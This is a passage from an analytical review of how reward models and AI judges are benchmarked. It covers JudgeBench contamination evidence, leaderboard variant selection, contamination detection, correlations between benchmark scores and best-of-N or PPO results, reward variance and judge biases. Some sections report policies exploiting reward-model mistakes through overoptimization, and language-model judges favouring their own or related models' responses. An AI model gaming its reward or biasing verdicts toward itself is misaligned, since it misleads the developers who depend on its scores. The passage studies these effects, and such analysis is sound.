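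The 40M model lost 21 items, two to three times as many as any other model, and fell behind the ordinary V2 Llama model. Wang concluded that the 40M model was substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the others, but cautioned that the test was imperfect and not definitive.

The v0.1 model is a useful control, although Wang didn't use it as one. Skywork released it a month before JudgeBench came out, so it can't have been fitted to JudgeBench, yet it lost about eight items. The edit itself therefore seems to make the task harder, perhaps because the repeated letters make the final answer easier to find. Only the extra 12 to 14 items that the 40M model lost need another explanation.

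Chance could account for some of these differences. The table gives only net losses, so we don't know how many verdicts changed from wrong to right. Suppose each of the two V2 Llama models gained five items, so that the 40M model lost 26 and the ordinary model lost 12. The standard error of the difference in net losses is then roughly the square root of the number of changed verdicts, √(26 + 5 + 12 + 5), or 6.9, and the observed difference of 14 is about two standard errors. If each model gained ten items, with the same net losses, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors. Publishing the individual verdicts would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

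The reversal in rank is weaker evidence than the drop, because the ordinary model's lead after the edit, 108 to 103, could easily be due to chance. Even on the original items, Wang's count for the ordinary model is three lower than the count implied by Skywork's published score.

Guessing would get 77 items right on average. The 40M model's margin over guessing fell from 47 items to 26, a loss of 45%, while v0.1's fell from 13 to 5, a loss of about 60%. By this measure, the 40M model depended less on the five-letter strings than v0.1, which can't have been fitted to them. But it lost a larger share of its margin than the other two V2 models, which lost 18% and 30%.

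If the extra drop is real, it shows that the 40M model relied on the template, not that it had memorized answers. Training on JudgeBench would produce that reliance, but so might the swapped pairs, the main difference between the 40M model and the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues mention that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. New questions in the JudgeBench template would help separate the explanations, because the model should do worse on them if it had memorized items but not if it had only learned the template.

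Wang tested only Skywork's models and had a stake in the comparison, because Skywork's V2 models had overtaken NVIDIA's open-data reward models, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) presented in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The NVIDIA models had reached 73.7% on JudgeBench and 82.4% on RM-Bench. These limitations are a reason to want a replication, but not to dismiss the result.

### Skywork's account

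Skywork attributes the V2 scores to better data. It collected 40 million public preference pairs and filtered them in two stages. In the first stage, people checked labels with the help of search engines and language models, and the team then looked for more pairs like the ones its current reward model got wrong. In the second, the team used a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs to help decide which of the remaining labels to trust. The mistakes that guided the search were on Skywork's own human-checked pairs, not on benchmarks. But the paper also charts benchmark scores across the eight rounds of the first stage, and if the team had those scores at the time, they could have influenced later choices.

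Liu and colleagues also removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. The sentence asking for five letters is 15 words long, so this filter should have caught any training prompt that contained it word for word. But the team judged about 23% of the flagged pairs to be false positives that only shared a common phrase with a benchmark. A pair that shared only the answer instruction could easily look like a false positive. If the team kept such pairs, the template could have entered the training data.

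A revised version of the paper adds a stricter check, which searches the prompts and both responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words and uses a language model to screen the matches. Skywork found no real contamination among the new matches. This makes verbatim copying unlikely, but string matching can still miss paraphrased items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) also points out.

Wang had objected that Skywork never tested the V2 models in use, but the revised paper does. Skywork trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning with several reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on four chat benchmarks. The policy trained with the ordinary V2 Llama model scored 40.9, compared with 34.4 for the one trained with the cleaned 27B model from 2024. On an internal set of human judgements, the V2 model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Both results suggest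 real improvement, although Skywork chose the training prompts and built the human test. Neither test includes the 40M model, the only one that Wang's test singled out.

RewardBench 2 is a more independent check because it came out in June 2025, too late for Skywork to use in its early experiments. In Skywork's results, the ordinary V2 Llama model beat the best earlier conventional model by 7.4 points on RewardBench 2. Its lead was 9.8 to 19.0 points on the five older benchmarks other than the nearly saturated RewardBench. The smaller lead on the newest benchmark could mean there was some fitting to the older ones, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and scoring, and 7.4 points on new items is still a large improvement. The evidence against the 40M model is suggestive, but there is much less reason to doubt the ordinary V2 model that leads RewardBench 2.

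### Trying many variants

Anyone can privately score any number of variants on a public benchmark without disclosing how many they tried. Even careful researchers usually report the best of several. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and, for each combination of base model and training data, list the best model from runs with different settings and random seeds. They disclose this, so readers can allow for it.

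In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. They argued that developers who can choose the best of many variants have an unfair advantage over those who submit one. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest test score.

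How well this answers the criticism depends on why the best variant won. Its score will be partly luck (the winner's curse), which new votes collected after release would remove. But a variant may also win because its style appeals to Arena voters. New votes from the same kind of voters would preserve that advantage, which is real on the Arena but perhaps not elsewhere.

### Remedies

Wang suggests that some benchmarks should keep their data closed, as Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard does. A hidden test set makes it much harder to train on the items, but unless the operator limits submissions, a developer can still test repeatedly and keep whichever changes raise the score. Hidden sets suit reward models with downloadable weights, which the operator can run privately. To test a commercial judge, the operator has to send the items to the company that runs it, which might later train on them.

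Keeping items secret also makes a benchmark harder to check. Researchers found the boxed-answer flaw in RewardBench because its items were public, and Wang's test required access to JudgeBench's items. An operator could reduce this problem by publishing old items whenever new ones replace them.

Fresh prompts help for a while. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that even a benchmark built to limit contamination can end up in training data if its items never change. One way around this, according to the survey, is LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new problems from programming contests. That works well for code because contest problems come with tests, but new preference pairs need new labels, which cost more.

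Another option is to choose benchmarks by date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model, which limits how much of them the base model could have seen. Clean preference data aren't enough to prevent contamination, because a reward model could inherit knowledge of test answers from its base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from public benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked items changed the models' ranking. The study isn't about reward models, but RM-Bench and PPE Correctness reuse existing test sets, so similar leaks could affect them.

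Detecting contamination afterwards is unreliable. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained reasoning models on test questions and tried ten detection methods. Several worked at first but became less accurate after a short period of reinforcement learning, even though the inflated scores remained. When training on the test questions was the final training step, most methods did little better than guessing. Many detection methods also rely on the probabilities a model assigns to text. A conventional reward model no longer produces these, because its developers have replaced the output layer with one that gives a score.

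The easiest remedy is to label each leaderboard model by whether its training data are public, as Wang proposes. RewardBench already had a flag for contaminated models, but a flag alone gives developers a reason to hide their data. Skywork's 2024 overlap came to light because it had published its data, but outsiders couldn't run the same check on the V2 models when they came out. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which honest sellers leave because buyers can't tell their goods from bad ones. A label would show readers which scores outsiders can check for overlap. It wouldn't reveal selection among versions, so leaderboards should also ask developers how many versions they scored before choosing one.

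## Testing whether rankings predict results in use

Researchers test whether a leaderboard helps people choose a reward model by using many reward models for the same task and comparing the results with the models' ranks. So far, rankings have predicted best-of-N results fairly well and reinforcement learning results poorly.

### Picking the best of 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 this way with 113 reward models. Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model before its preference training, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, including MATH, HumanEval+ for code and PopQA for factual questions. For each reward model, they calculated how well Tülu would have done by always giving the response the reward model scored highest. These results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and Math scores predicted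 maths and coding results well.

The 113 reward models range from very weak to strong, which raises the correlation. Among the 17 whose individual results the paper lists, the correlation is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three whose training labels Malik and colleagues had deliberately reversed. The lower correlation is still useful, and the three models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores were also the best three at picking responses.

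The 0.87 was measured with Tülu 3 8B SFT, which makes plenty of mistakes. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of the models' 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. A better reward model may therefore improve results only slightly when the model generating the responses is stronger.

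Best-of-N resembles a benchmark more than any other use does, because only the order of the scores affects which response is chosen. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, and show that it is not always optimal for reinforcement learning.

### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. They scored each policy on nine tasks and reported its best checkpoint across several training settings. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1. A version of Tülu trained on similar preference data with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, scored 60.3.

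Of the 17 reward models, nine started from the policy itself or a later version of it, and their training data included the prompts used for PPO. Five others differed from the policy in either their starting model or their prompts. Three of these started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two started from Tülu but learned only from Skywork's data, which has different prompts. The remaining three had reversed labels.

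| Group | Reward models | RewardBench 2, average (range) | Best-of-16, average | After PPO, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 60.6 (49.8 to 68.5) | 51.9 | 60.1 (59.5 to 60.7) |
| Mismatched | 5 | 69.4 (65.8 to 72.6) | 53.2 | 56.4 (54.5 to 58.5) |
| Reversed labels | 3 | 23.2 (6.1 to 41.4) | 36.8 | 49.5 (38.0 to 56.4) |

The mismatched models have the best benchmark scores, but produced worse policies than every matched model. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results therefore depends on which groups are in the calculation:

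| Models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three reversed models | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Nine matched models only | 0.71 | −0.26 |

For all 17 models, the PPO calculation is

r = 1,118 / √(5,256 × 464) = 0.72.

The worst reversed model, which dragged the policy down to 38.0, supplies 86% of the numerator. Without the reversed models, the calculation becomes

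r = −123.8 / √(567.6 × 52.0) = −0.72.

About 83% of this numerator comes from the gap between the matched and mismatched averages. The mismatched group averages 8.8 points higher on RewardBench 2 and 3.6 points lower after PPO, so a line through both groups slopes down even though the trend among the matched models is nearly flat. A developer can't use either 0.72 or −0.72 to predict how a reward model with a higher score will perform, because 0.72 mostly reflects the harm from a terrible reward model and −0.72 mostly reflects the harm from a mismatch.

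Among the nine matched models, the correlation is −0.26 (−4.8 / √(282 × 1.22)). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.79 to 0.49, so there may be no relationship. The best policy (60.7) came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on RewardBench 2, and a reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2. Reporting the best checkpoint probably narrowed these differences, since it leaves out how hard each reward model was to work with. But developers can also keep the best checkpoint, so the levelling off is relevant in practice.

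The effect of the starting model is clearest when the other training choices are the same. One matched reward model and two of the Llama-based ones were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The Llama-based models scored 72.6 and 72.1 on RewardBench 2, against 68.0 for the matched one. After PPO, however, their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8, against 60.4 for the matched model's policy. The reward model with the best benchmark score barely improved the policy. Training only on Skywork's data seems to matter less, since it lowered scores by 1 to 3 points.

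The three Llama-based models were the best of the 17 at picking among 16 responses, which Tülu 3 8B SFT had also written, so a poor ability to judge Tülu's responses can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that PPO changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike the ones it started with. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, which might push the policy in an unhelpful direction, though they didn't test this. When they reran the mismatched models with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original policy, the gap remained.

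This is one experiment with one policy, and the mismatch was fairly mild because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT both descend from the same Llama base model. To avoid technical complications, the experiment used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so we don't know how a Qwen-based reward model would have done.

Switching to another accuracy benchmark wouldn't have helped, because all four correlate negatively with PPO results among the 14 models without reversed labels. The correlation is −0.81 for RewardBench, −0.72 for both RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, and −0.29 for PPE Preference.

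### What researchers found in 2024

Zhou and colleagues raised doubts about RewardBench's practical value in October 2024, before RewardBench 2 came out. They had conventional reward models pick the best of five responses, then ranked the reward models by how well the chosen responses did on MixEval (a mixture of existing tests), Arena-Hard (helpfulness) and AdvBench (safety). These rankings correlated positively with RMB's but poorly with RewardBench's. RMB's lists generally predicted the results better than its pairs.

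The difference is less certain than it sounds, because RMB's leaderboard includes only eight conventional reward models, and with so few, Spearman's rho has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Later results from Malik and colleagues suggest that RewardBench scores somewhat predict best-of-N results. For the 14 models without reversed labels, RewardBench's correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.43, compared with 0.65 for RewardBench 2.

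Frick and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same language model separately with several reward models. They released the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena and ranked them by users' votes. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Frick and colleagues concluded that a better benchmark was needed and used the votes to find out which measurements in PPE predicted success. The PPO results from Malik and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that some of the highest-scoring reward models may have been a bad match for the language model they were used to train.

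Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled test in a synthetic setting. They found that a reward model's accuracy had a weak positive correlation with the quality of the policy trained with it, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that there are four responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and two reward models that rank them from highest to lowest:

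| Reward model | Ranking | Correct pairs | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 6 | Best response |
| Y | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3 of 6 | Worst response |

Reward models X and Y both have an accuracy of 50%, but X always picks the best response and Y always picks the worst. Accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, whereas selection and training depend most on mistakes near the top of the ranking.

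Wen and colleagues also found that how accuracy is measured strongly affects how well it predicts the policy's performance. Their slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommend using a fixed budget for more responses per prompt rather than more prompts. RewardBench 2's increase from two responses per prompt to four is consistent with that recommendation.

The later results for best-of-N support the view, reasonable in 2024, that RewardBench itself was the main problem and that a better benchmark would fix it. But the newer benchmarks had much the same problem with reinforcement learning, so part of the cause must be something that accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't measure.

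### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues identify one such factor, which is how much the reward model's scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses and learns to write more of those with above-average scores. If all its likely responses get nearly the same score, it has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

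For a given prompt and policy, reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy.

Consider an invented policy that gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score its responses as follows:

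| Response | How often the policy writes it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | About 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bad answer | About 50% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A gets all three pairs right. B wrongly prefers gibberish to a bad answer, so its accuracy is 67%. But the reward variance is about (0.01 / 2)² = 0.000025 for A and (1 / 2)² = 0.25 for B. Early in training, the push towards the good answer is proportional to

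(chance of a good answer) × (chance of a bad answer) × (difference in score),

which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 for B. The policy learns about 100 times more slowly from A. Nearly all of A's range goes to separating gibberish from real answers, which earns points on a benchmark but hardly ever matters to this policy.

A worse policy might write gibberish half the time and a bad answer the other half. Training with A would improve it quickly, because A's scores for the two differ by 0.99. Training with B would make it write more gibberish. The better reward model therefore depends on the policy, so no single ranking can be right for both policies.

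Razin and colleagues proved general versions of these points. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 10,000 times smaller, as in the example, this lower limit is about 22 times higher, and the actual time can grow by more. They also proved that training a simplified policy, with a separate adjustable number for each possible response, can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Training the same policy can be fast with a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong, if that model scores a single good response much higher than everything else.

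Multiplying A's scores by 100 would increase their variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale the scores separately for each prompt, which ought to weaken the effect. Razin and colleagues ran experiments with both GRPO and their main algorithm, RLOO, and argue that their conclusions apply to both.

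In the main experiment, they trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B. They used the scores of a reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
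|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate model with small gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did.

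These correlations come from six reward models, and the artificial one affects them strongly. In the first five rows, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the models in the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more for ordinary reward models. It does show that the usual kind of benchmark can mislead, because among these five models, accuracy on other models' responses mostly rises as accuracy on the policy's responses falls.

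A separate test used four public reward models with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. The model that produced the largest increase in true reward differed across policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward. High variance makes a policy learn faster, including from the reward model's mistakes.

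The Llama-based reward models might have ordered Tülu's responses correctly but given them similar scores, which would explain why they worked so well for best-of-16 but so badly for PPO. Measuring the variance of their scores on Tülu's responses would test this and take little compute.

### Overoptimization as a test

With enough training, a policy's reward can keep rising while its responses get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which true quality improves for a while and then often declines. To measure this without constantly collecting human ratings, Gao and colleagues introduced a set-up in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. The gold model labels the data used to train a smaller reward model. Researchers then optimize a policy against the smaller model and track the gold score to see when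 it starts to fall.

The same effect can appear in best-of-N, without any training. Frick and colleagues plotted the quality of the chosen response as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. On MBPP-Plus, a coding test, many reward models chose worse responses when they had more to choose from. InternLM2-7B-reward, for example, picked the correct response in 73% of pairs on MATH but only 44% on MBPP-Plus. A reward model that does worse than guessing on a task is likely to choose worse responses as the number of candidates rises. PPE therefore records both the highest quality a reward model reaches and the quality at 32 candidates.

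Researchers have also used overoptimization to improve benchmarks. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, whose scores had a strong positive correlation with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench's had only a weak one. The paper recommends making the right and wrong solutions as similar as possible and comparing each right solution with several wrong ones. This makes sense because optimizing a policy for reward will exploit any superficial feature that separates right solutions from wrong ones.

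*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025) also found that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimized policies. But Kim recommends using the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal. The work on reward variance gives one reason for caution, because a reward model whose scores hardly differ between responses would barely change the policy within a normal training budget and so would show little overoptimization.

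### Personalized RewardBench

In April 2026, Ma and colleagues tested whether their benchmark of individual users' wishes predicts results in use. They used six conventional reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train the policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model then scored the responses on how well they met each user's stated wishes.

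| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 70.9 | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 65.9 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 54.4 | 21.9 | 32.9 |

(All columns are averages over three domains. The policy scored 13.6 without any help.)

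The benchmark's ranking of six reward models correlated only weakly with their results in use, although Ma and colleagues describe it as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Spearman's rho was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The two earlier personalized test sets they compared it with had lower values, between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, rho would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

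The smallest reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, came last on the benchmark but second in both uses. Without it, rho would be 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. There is no good reason to exclude it, but a conclusion that depends so heavily on one model should be tested on more models. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings with confidence intervals based on the roughly 1,000 response pairs in each domain. Those intervals show how precisely they measured each reward model's accuracy, but they don't show how well the pattern would hold for other reward models.

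The PPO results also look unstable. The policy trained with the 8B Skywork model scored 36.1 in lifestyle but only 4.3 in art and about 2 in society. Ma and colleagues switched off the penalty for drifting from the original policy, so overoptimization is a likely cause. Two of the six policies averaged lower than the untrained one, whereas best-of-16 improved the average with all six reward models.

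The results still show that a general ranking can fail, even for best-of-N, when users want something the benchmark doesn't measure. The 8B Skywork model, which leads RewardBench 2, came fifth in best-of-16 and fourth in PPO here. InternLM2-7B-reward, about 31 points behind it on RewardBench 2, came first in both.

### Which uses a ranking can guide

A general ranking is a reasonable basis for choosing a best-of-N reward model if the task resembles the benchmark and the policy makes enough mistakes for the choice to matter. The score for the closest domain may be a better guide than the average. Trying the top few models on some of one's own prompts would also be worthwhile, and it takes little compute because the policy doesn't need training.

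For reinforcement learning, a ranking is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the two reward models that scored below random guessing on RewardBench 2 either left the policy about where it started or made it much worse. Among matched models that scored between about 50 and 70, a higher score made no visible difference. The top reward model on a leaderboard may also be a poor match for the policy, so instead of using it directly, Malik and colleagues advise developers to follow its recipe to train a new reward model from their own policy, ideally with prompts like those the policy will see.

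Choosing between the remaining candidates requires a test with the actual policy. One could start by sampling responses from it, labelling some pairs, and checking each reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores. Short training runs with the best two or three would then show which one helps. Measuring the results at several points during training, with something other than the reward model itself, is important because a reward model that produces the fastest early gains may also be the first to make the policy worse.

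## Ranking judges by single verdicts or by the system rankings they produce

Developers also use judges to compare whole AI systems, such as two versions of a chatbot. The judge compares or rates the systems' responses to many prompts, and the developers combine its verdicts into a ranking. RewardBench and similar benchmarks score a judge on single verdicts, but developers ranking systems need the combined verdicts to order the systems correctly.

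### How a less accurate judge can rank systems better

Suppose system P gives the better response to 60% of prompts and system Q to the other 40%. Judge 1 is right 70% of the time, whichever response is better. Judge 2 favours Q, so it is always right when Q's response is better but right only 70% of the time when P's is.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 70% | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 82% |
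| Verdicts for P | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 42% |
| System ranked first | P (right) | Q (wrong) |

If a judge's accuracy, a, is the same whichever system is better, and P is better on a share w of prompts, then P wins a share 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5) of the verdicts. Any accuracy above 50% therefore gives the right order if there are enough prompts. Judge 1 would need about 600 prompts for P's 54% share of its verdicts to be significantly above 50%, and a judge with 55% accuracy would need about 9,600. More prompts would only make Judge 2's wrong result look more certain.

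### JuStRank

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested this by having 48 judges score the responses of 63 systems to the 500 prompts of Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Eight of the judges were conventional reward models. The other 40 came from pairing each of ten language models with four prompts, which asked for a score from 0 to 100, a verbal rating, a yes or no, or a comparison with a response from GPT-4. The reference was a human ranking based on about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts.

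Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct came first with a Kendall's tau of 0.827, meaning it ordered about 91% of system pairs as the voters did. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B nearly matched it at 0.823, despite being about a ninth of the size. The 2025 revision by Gera and colleagues has the same leaderboard.

For ten of the judges, they also plotted these results against RewardBench scores and concluded that better judges of single responses are not always better at ranking systems. They added that their prompts differed from RewardBench's and that some newer reward models may have overfitted to it, either of which could also explain the mismatch.

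The agreement looks better with RewardBench 2. Five of the reward models have scores on both benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Tau, Bradley–Terry | Tau, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 0.819 | 0.823 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 0.778 | 0.786 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 66.5 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | about 56 | 0.717 | 0.728 |
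| InternLM2-7B-reward | 53.4 | 0.712 | 0.731 |

When a Bradley–Terry model combines the verdicts, ranking the reward models by accuracy on single verdicts gives the same order as ranking them by the system rankings they produce. With average scores, two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, which lowers Spearman's rho to 0.80. Five models are too few to settle the question, but these results give no sign that accuracy on single verdicts is a bad guide to choosing a reward model for this task.

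When a language model is used as a judge, its rank can depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's tau was 0.809 when it compared responses and 0.700 when it answered yes or no. Ranked with the five reward models in the Bradley–Terry column, it would place second with the comparison prompt and last with the yes-or-no prompt.

### Judges' preferences for particular systems

Gera and colleagues measured bias as the difference between a system's win rate according to a judge and its win rate among voters. They first corrected for decisiveness, their term for many judges' tendency to exaggerate differences between systems. When voters chose one system about 80% of the time, for example, Llama-3.1-405B often chose it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration doesn't change the order of two systems, and it makes the order clear from fewer prompts.

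The remaining biases affect the order. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56. Many judges also shared biases. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. A panel of these judges would probably repeat both errors.

One suspected cause of bias is self-preference, where a judge favours its own responses. The evidence for it in JuStRank is mixed. Of the 20 combinations of model and prompt that Gera and colleagues could check, only four showed a significant self-preference. Three were Llama-3-70B with different prompts, and the fourth was Llama-3.1-70B, which favoured itself by 16 points when it gave verbal ratings but not with any other prompt.

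A conventional reward model could likewise favour text from the model it was built on. A slight bias should have little effect on its own RewardBench 2 score, because Malik and colleagues used responses from 20 models, and the bias would help when the base model wrote the correct response but hurt when it wrote a wrong one. The bias would matter more when the reward model ranks systems that include its base model, though it would mostly reorder systems that are already close. Suppose it adds 0.2 to the base model's scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. A base model that should win 47% of its comparisons with a rival would then win 52% and move ahead, while one that should win only 40% would win 45% and stay behind.

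### Close systems

Judges in general also have more trouble ranking systems that are close in quality. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, got a Spearman's rho of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena by having Llama-3.1-70B compare responses to the Arena Hard prompts. But a wide range of systems makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and agreement dropped sharply when the researchers calculated Kendall's tau only from pairs of systems with similar Arena ratings. They had left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so uncertainty about which system voters preferred doesn't easily explain the drop. Developers who compare two versions of the same model are usually comparing systems this close.

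Gao and colleagues also ranked the judges themselves in three ways:

1. by how well their system rankings matched Chatbot Arena's;
2. by their accuracy on single human-labelled comparisons;
3. by how well their system rankings matched the human ranking when both came from the same labelled comparisons.

The third ranking is useful because the first two differ in both their data and what they measure. The second and third use the same prompts and responses, so these can't explain a change in rank between them. The paper found that judges that were accurate on single comparisons did not always rank systems accurately, and it recommends testing judges on the ranking task directly.

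### Judge leaderboards in 2026

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) also used the same comparisons for both measures. Five current judges decided 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems from 2025. Each comparison had one human vote. Cohen's kappa measures how well a judge's verdicts matched the votes, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last three columns show how much more a judge favoured a company's systems than the voters did, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0.

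| Judge (company) | Kappa, single votes | Tau, system ranking | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.302 | 0.889 | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.266 | 0.889 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.217 | 0.667 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.202 | 0.667 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 |
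| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.052 | 0.167 | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 |

The two measures rank the judges in the same order, apart from ties in tau, but the gaps between judges are much larger for system rankings. Nine systems make 36 pairs. The best two judges each reversed two of these pairs, Sonnet and Opus each reversed six, and Luna reversed 15.

The judges' preferences help explain these results. Voters put systems from Google and OpenAI in the top four places and Anthropic's three systems in the bottom three. The more a judge favoured Anthropic's systems, the less its ranking matched the voters'. Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

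This table gives only limited evidence of self-preference. Flash-Lite favours Google's systems, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, favours them nearly as much. Both judges may simply exaggerate the voters' own order. Gera and colleagues corrected for this decisiveness, but Han and Kim did not. Exaggeration can't explain why Opus and Sonnet favour Anthropic's systems, since voters ranked those last. But Luna, an OpenAI model, favours them even more, so it's also possible that all three judges favour some feature of Claude's responses. An analysis by the Arena team in September 2026, which Han and Kim summarise, provides more direct evidence of self-preference. Most of the 12 models in it favoured their own responses and those of closely related models.

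A low tau here also doesn't prove that a judge is bad. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than the voters do. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance. The human reference can itself be fragile at the top. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) shows that removing five chosen votes from an Arena dataset of 57,477 changed first place.

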